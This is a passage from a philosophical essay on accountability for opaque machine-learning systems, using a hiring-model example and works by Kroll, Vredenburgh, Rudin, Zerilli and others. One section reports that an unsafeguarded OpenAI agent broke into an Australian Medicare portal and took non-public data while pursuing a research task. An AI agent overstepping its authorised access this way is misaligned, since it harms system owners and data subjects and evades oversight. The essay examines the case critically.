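Kiener's blameless engineers did everything anyone could expect of them. The computer scientist Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, doubts that this is true of many people who cite opacity as an excuse. People build a computer system for a purpose, and whoever puts it into use has decided that it is fit for that purpose. Either they had reasons for this decision, which others can examine, or they decided without any. Kroll criticizes companies that apply a learning program to data without asking what the results should capture. If such a system causes harm, he says, we should call it "malpractice" instead of calling the system inscrutable.

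He thinks people can understand a system without following its calculations. They can study its design, including its goals and the compromises its makers accepted, or its inputs, outputs and effects. Aircraft engineers begin with invariants, properties that must always hold. For example, when a pilot moves a control, the corresponding surface on the aircraft must respond, so the engineers install several devices to move it in case one fails.

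An employer could write invariants for a screening model. One could require that an applicant's score stay the same when only her name changes, which anyone with black-box access can test on sample applications. Another could require that no applicant who meets every advertised requirement be rejected before a person has read her file. The employer could apply this second rule without understanding the model, and it would have ensured that a person read the applicant's file.

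Kroll also asks developers to check both that a pattern predicts the outcome and that it makes sense. A lender's model might learn that well-dressed people tend to have higher incomes and repay their loans. Since good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, he thinks a proper review should reject a model that relies on them, however strong the correlation. Career breaks may be similar, since they might predict whom past recruiters turned down without making anyone worse at the job.

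Kroll's claim that no system is wholly inscrutable is easier to defend than his suggestion that inscrutability is always a choice. Good tests and records can show that a model is fit to screen applications, but they don't explain why a particular woman scored 41. Kroll accepts that such explanations may be unnecessary, and he considers an individual right to them a poor remedy. Tests also miss problems that nobody thought to test for. Kroll wrote before employers could adapt a general-purpose language model to recruitment. No one can write a complete specification for a model with so many uses, although an employer can still specify what it wants from the screening.

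Kroll points out that doctors cannot foresee every outcome either, and that we still punish them when they fall below an accepted standard of care. This comparison meets the same objection as the one with bridges, because medicine has settled standards of care and AI may not. But an employer that did no testing and kept no records would fall below any standard a profession might plausibly adopt.

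### Who is to blame and who must pay

A charge of malpractice usually implies both that someone did wrong and that someone has to pay. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that deciding who is to blame and deciding who must compensate the victim require different information, and that answering one question does not settle the other.

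Whether the head of recruitment is to blame depends on what warnings she received and what else she could have bought. A law that made employers compensate every qualified applicant they turned away would apply regardless of those facts. Opacity therefore matters more for deciding who is to blame than for deciding who must compensate. An examiner might need the model's internals to work out whether the developer could have noticed the fault, but would seldom need them to work out who used the model.

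Compensation can also hide the fact that no one has answered for a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that focusing only on who must pay leads people to overlook other aspects of responsibility. An employer could send the applicant a cheque without telling her what went wrong.

### How responsible people escape

Many people are answerable for an opaque system, and some are also at fault, yet few of them answer for it. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. She and three co-authors revised them for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). The paper attributes the barriers to the way companies make and sell software and to the mystique that surrounds computers, not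 to an essential feature of software.

Software has always had many makers, and machine learning adds more. One team defines the task, another collects the data, and a third trains many models and keeps the one that scores best on a chosen measure. That last team may start from a model that a large company trained for general use. If the resulting model penalises career breaks, each of these groups can blame another. Cooper and colleagues think tracing such a harm to its source is difficult but technically possible.

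The second barrier is the habit of treating errors as an unavoidable part of programming. In 1996, a programmer who dismissed a fault as a bug was often making an excuse. The excuse is more plausible today because every statistical model gets some cases wrong, and engineers are suspicious of a model that makes no errors on its test. People can also blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting.

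Developers can switch between these two defences. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy, as its engineers promised. When a patient asks about the tumour it missed, the engineers can reply that the system is performing within its guaranteed error rate, which leaves out that someone decided 94% was good enough. If she does not accept this, they can call her case a bug. An employer could treat the rejected applicant in the same way.

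The fourth barrier is that technology companies claim strong property rights in their products while disclaiming responsibility for the harm those products cause. Some refuse independent audits because they say the system is a trade secret. Cofone reports that UnitedHealth fought for years to limit what it had to disclose about its care-forecasting tool. Others blame the customer, as Cooper and colleagues say Tesla has done over accidents involving its Autopilot system.

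The barriers can weaken, as they did when many computer scientists treated unfair predictions as a defect and developed methods to correct it, instead of dismissing them as an unavoidable result of biased data. An error that people once accepted as inevitable can come to look like negligence. But this change took place mostly among researchers, and it does not oblige any employer to answer to the applicant. Cooper and colleagues therefore also want standards of care, audits at each stage of development, and liability without fault for some harms that many people produce together.

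### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent, a system that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks by itself, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally on an unreleased model. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, the agent's task was to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, failed to get restricted data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached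 patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that he apologised and called the breach accidental and the company's response "not good enough". When asked why nobody had contacted ministers at once, he said staff had thought of it as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, KBC reported in *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

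In these accounts, Kwon does not use the excuse that nobody could inspect the model. The most obvious fault is that OpenAI knew about the breach for about four weeks before it told anyone in Australia, and the model's weights have no bearing on that. The weights also do not explain why the company took until August to notice the breach. It had records of the agent's activity but found the incident only when it reviewed them, after its agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face. This resembles Smith's doctor, who left his journal unread, more than Matthias's unpredictable machine.

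Blame for the breach itself is harder to assign. OpenAI had chosen to run an agent without the usual safeguards where it could reach other people's computers. Unauthorised access is a foreseeable kind of harm in those conditions, even if perhaps nobody could have predicted that a question about skin medicines would lead to it. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for improper use of the internet, and that this had allowed it to report a later hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. Kroll would see the lack of such an alarm in June as a design choice. The testimony supports him to some extent, although it does not show how easily OpenAI could have built the alarm earlier.

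The barriers appear in this case too. OpenAI wrote in its email that "an OpenAI model identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. That may be accurate, but it leaves out the people who set the task and removed the safeguards. Services Australia also played a part. It was running a server with a security flaw, took almost 36 hours to open the email, and needed nine days to inform the prime minister's office. OpenAI had been reporting voluntarily, and Kwon told the inquiry that the company was still trying to work out its standard for doing so. He said it would support a legal duty to disclose such incidents.

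Kiener's account fits the hearing fairly well. Many people had contributed to the breach, the committee could not question them all, and Kwon came forward to answer for the company after its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. The answer did not satisfy everyone. The government set up a taskforce, and the affair strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027. The government mainly wanted rules that would bind OpenAI next time, which neither an apology nor blame for an individual engineer could provide.

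Some of the answer is also hard to check. OpenAI said in its email that there was no evidence the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords, but Dinheiro Vivo lists credentials among the things the agent consulted. The company offered to brief Services Australia and supply supporting evidence, but the relevant logs belong to OpenAI. The agency's staff started to investigate only after reading the email, so if OpenAI had never searched those logs, or had not disclosed what it found, the committee might not have known there was anything to ask about.

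## The view that accountability requires a system others can inspect

The Australian committee could question OpenAI's Jason Kwon because the company had reported the breach. The rejected applicant has only a form letter, and she cannot appeal effectively without knowing the grounds for the decision. If the software lost her degree, she should send the certificate again. If the model marked her down for a career break, she should argue that the break has no bearing on the job. She does not know which applies, and whoever hears her appeal has nothing to check her complaint against. Defenders of the oversight claim start from this difficulty and ask what the employer owes her and the public.

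### Knowing the rules

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified for them, but every employer turned him down. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the American employment regulator.

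Most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father, and Vredenburgh doubts many of them would have complained on the same evidence. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the score is probably a poor sign of it. She needs to know why the employer thinks the score matters before she can say what is wrong with using it.

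Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy, which is people's interest in being able to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives to meet them, and get mistakes corrected. Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, can do none of this because nobody tells him the charge or how the court works. Vredenburgh thinks this interest is strongest in institutions that give some people authority over others and that nobody can realistically avoid, including private ones that distribute important goods. Employers are hard to avoid in this sense because the applicant probably needs a job from one of them.

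On this view, people have a right to know the relevant rules and the reasons for them. An employer might tell an applicant that it marks down career breaks of more than two years because skills in the trade go out of date quickly. She could then object that her own skills do not. To plan, she needs to know what generally works, for instance that people who take a refresher course tend to do well in the job.

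A right must also not place too heavy a burden on those who have to respect it. Vredenburgh would therefore let the employer keep its complicated model and explain it through simpler rules that roughly match its results, without giving the full history of each score. People who cannot use the rules unaided should have free expert help. She gives the example of an Australian programme that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by assuming that people earned their income evenly through the year. It sent many mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without knowing how the system had handled their own case.

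The applicant may get less from this right than she hoped. Vredenburgh considers a single employer's decision less serious than a refusal of credit, and leaves open how many hiring decisions require an explanation. It may be enough that all applicants have the same opportunity to learn the criteria, and that the employer has to justify its procedure when there is evidence of unfairness. For serious harms and entitlements, Vredenburgh is stricter and would rule out opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to comply. Her reasoning suggests that hiring would be closer to these cases if most employers in a trade bought the same model, because one low score would then shut the applicant out of the trade.

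Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject a general right to an explanation in *No right to an explanation*. According to the research group MINT (2025), they consider such a right often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Vredenburgh answers part of this objection by making the duty to explain depend on the stakes. She also accepts that an explanation cannot get a decision overturned if there is no appeals process.

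### Checking the power of the state

In March 2025 the American Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced the "Catch and Revoke" policy. His department would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups, and would cancel the visas of students the tool identified. Within about six weeks there were reports of 1,400 cancelled visas. Officials at first cited a 1952 immigration law and later mentioned only a check of criminal records. They showed the students no evidence and did not explain how the tool had been used.

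In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk uses this case to argue that opaque decisions undermine democratic accountability. A government enforces its decisions on everyone, and citizens can restrain it only if they can demand a justification and reject a bad one. If people outside the department cannot know whether it cancelled a visa over a post praising an attack, a joke that the tool misread or an official's dislike of a protest, they cannot tell whether the decision was sound, an honest mistake or an abuse of power.

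Pamuk is dissatisfied with the two usual remedies. One is to give each person a counterfactual explanation, which names a change that would have led to a different result. The applicant might learn that she would have scored 63 without her career break. Such explanations are fairly easy to produce, but the recipient has to take them on trust and learns only how to adapt to the system. Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that advises parents to give up alcohol or move house if they want to keep their child. The parents could hardly refuse the advice and could not question it.

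The other remedy is to publish as much as possible about the model. Few citizens could interpret the material, and government officials often don't understand the systems they use either. Both would depend on experts, who often work for the companies that built the systems.

Pamuk wants governments to justify the system as a whole by explaining why they set it up, what it predicts and how well, and who gains and loses from it. If the applicant had applied to a city council, the council would have to defend its decision to predict whom past recruiters had invited, and say how many qualified people this excludes. Residents could judge the answer without seeing the model's weights. But somebody with access to the test results would have to confirm the council's figures, so this proposal still requires inspection in the broad sense.

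In *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems of automated decision-making?* (2025), Hannah Smith makes a similar complaint about explanations of individual decisions. A claimant may learn why an algorithm refused her benefits and still know nothing about where its data came from or the supplier's commercial interests.

The democratic argument applies less directly to a private employer, because the employer does not act in the applicant's name and she cannot vote it out. She has to rely on a regulator, or on Vredenburgh's argument, which also covers private institutions.

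### Whether anyone considered her

Pamuk also refers to work by Grant, Behrends and Basl on how algorithmic systems can fail to give people due consideration. This complaint is different because it could be justified even if the score was right and the applicant did not want to appeal. A teacher might mark essays without reading them, by copying marks from a sealed machine that has always agreed with good examiners. Even if every pupil got the mark she deserved, a pupil could fairly say that her teacher had not considered her work.

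The recruiter who sees only a score of 41 is in the teacher's position. To consider the applicant properly, he would have to give sensible weight to the facts about her that bear on the job. He cannot tell whether the score reflects her experience, her career break or the layout of her application, so he cannot know whether the relevant facts counted at all.

This argument seems too broad, because it would also count against employers who accept a doctor's certificate that somebody is fit for heavy work, even though they could not follow the doctor's reasoning. A defender can answer that the doctor has examined the person and weighed what she found. The employer has delegated the judgment to someone who is able to make it, has duties of her own and can answer questions. When an opaque model produces the score, it may be that no one at the developer or the employer has weighed the facts about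 this applicant.

That answer would also count against a written scorecard, since a program that adds up points does not consider anybody. But the people who wrote the scorecard had to decide which facts should matter and how much, and others can dispute their choices. If this is enough for due consideration, the employer owes the applicant rules that somebody has thought about, but not always a human reader. It is also unclear how much consideration each person can expect when thousands apply for one job.

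### Keeping the model away from the final decision

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, divides the reasons for wanting explanations into outcome-based reasons, which concern whether decisions turn out right, and procedural reasons, which concern how an institution treats people whatever the result. He thinks even someone who cares only about outcomes should usually want explanations, because people are bad at judging when to follow an opaque system.

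He cites an experiment in which Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 candidates with AI help. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, and spent less time and effort on the task. People can also rely on AI too little. In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive and then saw the answer of a system that was right 86% of the time. They kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements and were right 53.9% of the time, slightly less often than people without advice.

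It is less certain that explanations would solve this problem. Buijsman reports that showing people which features most influenced a system's output has improved their performance little or not at all. A few studies had better results with explanations designed for the particular task. He takes this to mean that current methods don't yet make systems understandable, but a sceptic could say the benefit of explanations remains mostly unproven.

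His procedural reasons include Vredenburgh's, along with Seth Lazar's argument that AI gives some people power over others and that such power needs democratic legitimacy even when it is used well. Buijsman does not conclude that institutions should give up opaque systems. They should avoid systems whose output has nearly the same content as the final decision, and he describes three uses that he thinks satisfy both groups of reasons:

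- A hospital system suggests which tests would reduce doctors' uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The doctors make the diagnosis from test results they understand.
- In a breast-screening trial, one radiologist and an AI system examined the images independently, and either could send a woman for further tests.
- A health insurer automatically pays claims that receive a high score. An employee judges all the others without any help from the AI and can explain each refusal.

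The model in the hiring example fails this test, because a score of 41 is effectively a rejection. The employer could copy the insurer by inviting the highest scorers automatically and having a recruiter read every other application without seeing the score. The applicant would then get reasons from a recruiter who had read her application.

Unlike an insurer, which can pay every valid claim, an employer has a limited number of interviews. If the model fills 40 of the 50 places, the recruiter can only choose among the remaining applicants for the other ten, and nobody can tell an applicant why those 40 people came before her. Buijsman says that approved claims do not need to be open to challenge. That is reasonable when approving one person does not reduce anyone else's chances, but interviewing one applicant may mean not interviewing another.

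Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system produces better final decisions despite these difficulties, the outcome-based reasons no longer count against it, but the procedural reasons would remain.

### Choosing a model that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks institutions should first try to build a model that people can understand. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the calculation secret. Rudin reports that a list of three rules is about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences.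 It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

A program called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when that rule reduces error by at least one percentage point. Developers avoid such models partly because finding the best list is a hard computing problem, and partly because a company can charge for a secret formula more easily than for three published rules.

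Short models also reduce the chance of clerical mistakes. If each entry on a 130-entry form has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. A defendant who can see the three rules can check his own age and record.

Rudin rejects the compromise that Vredenburgh accepts, in which an institution keeps its complicated model and explains it with a simpler one. If the simple model always agreed with the complicated one, she argues, nobody would need the complicated one, but if it agrees nine times out of ten, it gives the wrong account for one person in ten. An applicant might still find such an explanation useful for planning, since it describes what usually happens, but it is much less useful in an appeal because her case may be an exception.

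Rudin suggests a legal rule under which, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker alternative would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further than Rudin's rule, arguing that black boxes should not make high-stakes decisions unless this is absolutely necessary, and that it may never be. Rudin's rule would allow an opaque model wherever it is more accurate, though she wrote that she had not yet come across a high-stakes task that required one.

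Language models make that permission more important. Rudin's evidence comes mainly from structured data, such as tables with columns for age and number of arrests, but job applications consist largely of free text. A language model can recognise that an applicant has run a warehouse even if she never calls herself a manager, which a list of three rules cannot do. If the language model is better at finding good candidates, Rudin's rule lets the employer use it. Lawmakers in the European Union have not gone as far as Rudin wanted either. Pamuk notes that the AI Act does not require a fully transparent model.

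Rudin's approach could still influence how employers use language models. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the data included free-text reports of faults. Her team turned the records into meaningful features, and the most accurate models they found were short ones built from those features. An employer could have a language model extract facts from each application, such as qualifications and years of experience, and then score them by written rules. The extraction would remain opaque, but applicants could check every extracted fact against their applications. Only a test could show whether this was as accurate as letting the language model judge the whole text, and Rudin's weaker proposal would require the employer to run one.

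### A justification instead of a view inside

Anyone can read the three rules from Broward County, but a 19-year-old man can still ask why his age and sex should count against him in court. Some philosophers conclude that people need a justification of the decision, which seeing the algorithm does not provide.

They argue that the facts a model uses to reach a result are often not the facts that make the result correct, because models commonly rely on proxies. If a full inspection showed that the applicant's postcode had lowered her score, she would know how the 41 came about but not whether she was unsuitable for the job. She might learn more from a letter saying that the job requires a forklift licence and that her application mentions none. She could check this, dispute it or get a licence, whether or not the model had taken licences into account. On this view, a second program could even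 write the justification afterwards, as long as the recruiter and the applicant can judge it on its merits.

A reasonable justification can hide an unfair system. Suppose a hiring model in effect demands seven years of experience from women and five from men. A woman with six years receives a letter saying that the job requires seven, which sounds fair, while a man with six years gets an interview. Defenders of justification correctly reply that an auditor can discover this by comparing many decisions and the reasons given for them, without opening the model. But the auditor would need the employer's records, including those of successful applicants. Their reply therefore weakens the case for examining the model's internals, but not the case for other kinds of inspection.

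It also relies on the recruiter to read each justification critically and overrule the model when the reasons are poor. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study paid less attention as the advice they received got better. If the recruiter here does the same, the letter will give reasons that nobody acted on.

### Who asks the questions, and by what standard

An auditor who has all the records still needs a standard to judge them by. Johnson argues that accountability for algorithms mostly lacks such standards, and she compares algorithms with bridges. When a bridge collapses because a beam has failed, investigators ask whether the manufacturer made the beam badly, the designers specified the wrong size, the builders fitted it incorrectly or the operator allowed too much weight on the bridge. Each question refers to an accepted norm and to somebody who was supposed to follow it.

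She finds few comparable norms for algorithms. Developers have informal habits for choosing data and for deciding when a model is accurate enough, but nobody has stated them clearly enough for public use, and organisations adopt these systems largely as they see fit. So the applicant might learn that the model rejects one qualified person in five and still be unable to show that the employer did anything wrong, because no one has decided what rate is acceptable.

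Johnson would also like to see more forums. She mentions the press, campaign groups and professional associations, as well as Ben Shneiderman's proposal for reviews of disasters that involve algorithms. Such a review would probably not help the applicant, because one lost interview is not a disaster and the harm becomes visible only when someone counts thousands of them.

This is a good objection to the view that publishing a model would make its owner accountable. It does not show that overseers can manage without inspection, and Johnson accepts that transparency can help. The investigators at the bridge can examine the broken beam, but a rule against marking applicants down for career breaks would do little for this applicant if nobody could find out whether the model had broken it.

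## The view that people are just as opaque and a tested record is enough

People who object to opaque models seldom object to human recruiters, though nobody can inspect a recruiter's reasoning either. Suppose the employer gives up the model and asks a recruiter to read every application. He spends two minutes on the applicant's file, feels that something is missing and rejects it. If she asks why, he will probably mention her career break and believe what he says. But he may have been tired, or he may have disliked the way she writes, and nobody can look inside his head to find out.

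Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that this is a double standard. If they are right, the duty claim rules out human recruiters as well as opaque models, and the oversight claim is too strong in requiring access to a model's internals.

### Reasons that leave out the process

They suggest that loan officers rely heavily on first impressions, and quote a researcher who says that a well-groomed young person has a better chance of a loan than an unshaven one. This is an observation rather than a measurement, but psychologists have long known that people can be mistaken about their own reasons.

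Judges are a harder case for the argument because the law expects them to explain their decisions, but a judge's written reasons may not show how the judge reached the decision. A judge may settle on a fair outcome first and then search the precedents for something to support it. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was telling the truth, because only the trial judge saw the witness. Zerilli and colleagues also cite a review which found that hostile publicity before a trial affects judges and jurors in similar ways.

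In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues reply that no judge or loan officer could meet that standard, and they fear the standard would keep the most capable systems out of the fields that could gain most from them.

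They still think the law should give people a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions. Their disagreement is about what it should contain.

### The kind of explanation we ask of people

They describe it using a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we can explain what something does in three ways. From the physical stance, we refer to its matter and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we refer to how its parts work together, like a child who knows what the buttons on a video recorder are for. From the intentional stance, we treat it as an agent that acts on beliefs and desires.

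Zerilli and colleagues give the example of Mary, who stays home on Saturday night because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. A scientist might one day explain her choice by describing billions of her neurons, but her friends would learn nothing useful from that. When we ask people to justify a decision, we want the first kind of explanation, from the intentional stance. It is short, picks out the few factors that mattered and tells us why they did one thing rather than another. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that we should ask for the same kind of explanation from an algorithm and should usually prefer it to a description of the algorithm's internals.

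They borrow examples from research on car insurance. One explanation lists the facts that raised or lowered a driver's predicted risk, with plus and minus signs to show how strongly. Another, a counterfactual explanation of the kind Pamuk finds inadequate, is that the driver would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. A separate program can produce such explanations by sending the model slightly altered inputs. The employer could use one of these explanations to tell the applicant that her career break lowered her score more than anything else.

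These statements are probably not like Mary's. We understand why she stayed at home because we can see why someone saving for a house would want to spend less. The applicant can learn from a list of plus and minus signs which facts moved her score, but not why anyone should think they matter. Vredenburgh thinks she needs to know why they matter before she can object. If we require only a list of influences from the model, we hold it to a lower standard than we hold a recruiter.

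Zerilli and colleagues want the standard to depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a system makes the decision. For parole or medical screening, they would require some form of certification and regular independent checks of how well the person or system performs. For film recommendations, certification might be enough. Critics say software needs stricter treatment because one program can affect millions of people. Zerilli and colleagues answer that a supreme court's rulings can too, and that a wider reach simply raises the stakes.

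Critics also point out that a bad judge can lose her post, while an algorithm has nothing to lose. Zerilli and colleagues reply that we threaten people with penalties because they have motives to behave badly, which machines lack. Their reply overlooks the people who make and use the machines. A developer can save money by skipping tests, and an employer by interviewing fewer people. Penalties can influence both, but only if someone can find out what they did.

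### Why the recruiter seems easier to understand

Most people would still say that they understand a recruiter better than a model. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, tested how well founded that belief is in three online experiments with about 400 people each. There was one each on predicting whether a prisoner would reoffend, assessing job applicants from video interviews, and diagnosing arthritis from scans. In each experiment, half the participants read that a person did the job and half that an algorithm did it.

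Everyone rated how well they understood the way the decision was made, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Some gave their rating straight away. The others first had to explain the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they could not. The average ratings were:

| Decision-maker | Rated straight away | Rated after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm predicting reoffending | 3.96 | 3.03 |
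| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing applicants | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain the process lowered people's confidence in every case, but more when the decision-maker was human. The recruiter's lead over the algorithm shrank from 1.77 points to 0.80, and the judge's lead almost disappeared.

The researchers think people imagine how they would make a decision and assume that another person makes it the same way. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a prisoner will reoffend, and told others that people find it very difficult. After trying to explain the judge's method, those who heard it was easy lowered their rating of how well they understood him by 1.38 points, compared with 0.48 for those who heard it was difficult. What participants heard made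 no significant difference to their ratings for the algorithm. In another experiment, people who had first written about how they differed from a radiologist were also less overconfident about understanding one.

These results give us good reason to distrust the feeling that we know how a recruiter thinks. But Bonezzi and colleagues assumed that recruiters and models are equally opaque, and their results do not show it. The experiments measured how well participants believed they understood a decision process that the decision-maker had not explained to them. Also, someone who cannot describe how recruiters judge a video may still correctly predict that none of them will reject an applicant because of her file's format.

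### Opaque in a different way

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, thinks this kind of predictability matters more than how much a decision-maker can explain. He reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.

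Hill rejects the second premise. He argues that the nature of the hidden processes matters, even if people and AI systems can tell us equally little about how they reach their decisions. Human processes evolved slowly and in similar environments, so they are much the same in everyone, and we have long experience of the results. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue whatever goals their developers set.

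His most extreme example, borrowed from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that a powerful AI might follow its instructions in a strange way and turn the universe into paper clips. No human decision-maker would choose to do that, however little we know about her brain. His more ordinary worry is that an opaque model might discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect than the forms of human prejudice people have learned to look for. Replying that human recruiters are prejudiced too does not address this concern.

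Hill denies applying a double standard. He says that if a new kind of human appeared whose hidden thinking was as varied and unfamiliar as that of AI systems, we should not trust them with our decisions either. In his view, trust should depend on how far the hidden processes are "stable, uniform, and safe".

Hill is most persuasive about cases that nobody has tested. However, recruiters may turn away the same kinds of people for generations, so a familiar process is not necessarily safe. A single model can also be more consistent than a person. If the developer has fixed its weights, it may score the same application at 41 every time, whereas a recruiter might invite the applicant on Monday and reject her on Friday. An employer that has tried such a model on thousands of applications may know its tendencies better than those of a recruiter who joined last week. Hill's argument therefore supports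 wide testing, repeated whenever the developer changes the model. It supports inspecting the model's internal workings only if an examiner could find dangers there that the tests had missed.

### When reasons are not enough

*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) describes two kinds of situation in which we need more from an algorithm than we ask of people.

One is a malfunction. In 2018 a Boeing 737 Max operated by Lion Air crashed and killed 189 people. Software that adjusted the angle of the aircraft relied heavily on one sensor. When that sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, we can say that the system falsely believed the nose was too high and decided to lower it. An engineer could learn very little from that, because many designs could have produced the same false belief. She needs to know that the failure of one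 sensor was enough to bring the aircraft down, which is an explanation from the design stance.

Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that we sometimes explain human behaviour in this way too. When a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, we explain the shouting by the disorder, not by a wish to offend. But scientists know too little about the brain to explain most human decisions this way, while engineers can often do so for software. Engineers can also redesign the software, which makes them more responsible for what it does than anyone is for another adult's choices. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention privacy as a possible reason for treating people differently, since a recruiter could object to having his brain examined and a model has no such right.

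The other situation arises when no explanation from the intentional stance is available. They imagine a network that recognises dogs in pictures, taking the colours of 1,200 pixels as its inputs. Somewhere inside, it might combine four of them into a feature such as

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

and rely on the result. Nobody can put such a quantity into words as a belief about dogs. Dennett allows us to attribute beliefs to a system only if doing so helps us to predict its behaviour, and here it may not. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a system a proper black box and argue that we can explain its output only from the design stance.

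A second program could still give an approximate explanation in ordinary words, but they doubt that anyone could confirm that it matched what the network had done. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that such approximations can help clinicians understand a system well enough to use it, make fewer mistakes with it and justify their decisions. That seems a reasonable defence of explanations for everyday use, but it does not answer Rudin's objection that an approximation may be wrong about the case in dispute.

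Much of this dispute comes from treating different people's needs as the same. Zerilli and colleagues are mostly concerned with people who receive decisions, such as the applicant, who has little use for the formula above. Günther and Kasirzadeh's crash example concerns people who have to find and repair a fault. An employer could owe the applicant a few clear reasons and owe an investigator the design documents. Neither side has shown that the other's kind of explanation is useless, and Zerilli and colleagues leave room for more technical checks when they ask for audits of high-stakes systems.

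### Treatments that nobody can explain

Another defence of opaque systems rests on medical practice rather than on how well people explain themselves. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often have good evidence that a treatment works without knowing why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

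London adds that convincing explanations have sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they thought this would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. Since theories in medicine are often incomplete or wrong, London trusts careful tests more than explanations. If an opaque system finds more disease than a readable one, choosing the readable one means that some patients will lose their health or their lives, and he calls a general preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

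He does not extend this to every field. Structural engineers know a great deal about why bridges stand and can explain their decisions in terms of causes. Hiring resembles medicine in that nobody has a complete theory of who will do a job well, but an employer also chooses what to look for. A trial can show whether lithium steadies a patient's mood, but it cannot settle whether a career break should count against an applicant, because that is partly a question of what is fair.

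London also discusses a well-known case in which a test record was easy to misread. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Rich Caruana and his colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under the usual care. He argues that it would have been dangerous only if a hospital had used it to decide who needed care, which nobody had tested it for.

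So he wants regulators to approve each system only for the decisions it has been tested on. This rule matters just as much in hiring, where a developer could truthfully report 95% accuracy for a model that only predicts which applicants past recruiters invited.

In a review of the medical debate, Blackman finds the case against black boxes compelling when they act autonomously, but does not extend it to all medical AI that lacks explanations. A doctor may weigh the system's advice against other evidence. In the hiring example, a score below the cut-off automatically means rejection, so the model is closer to the autonomous systems Blackman warns against.

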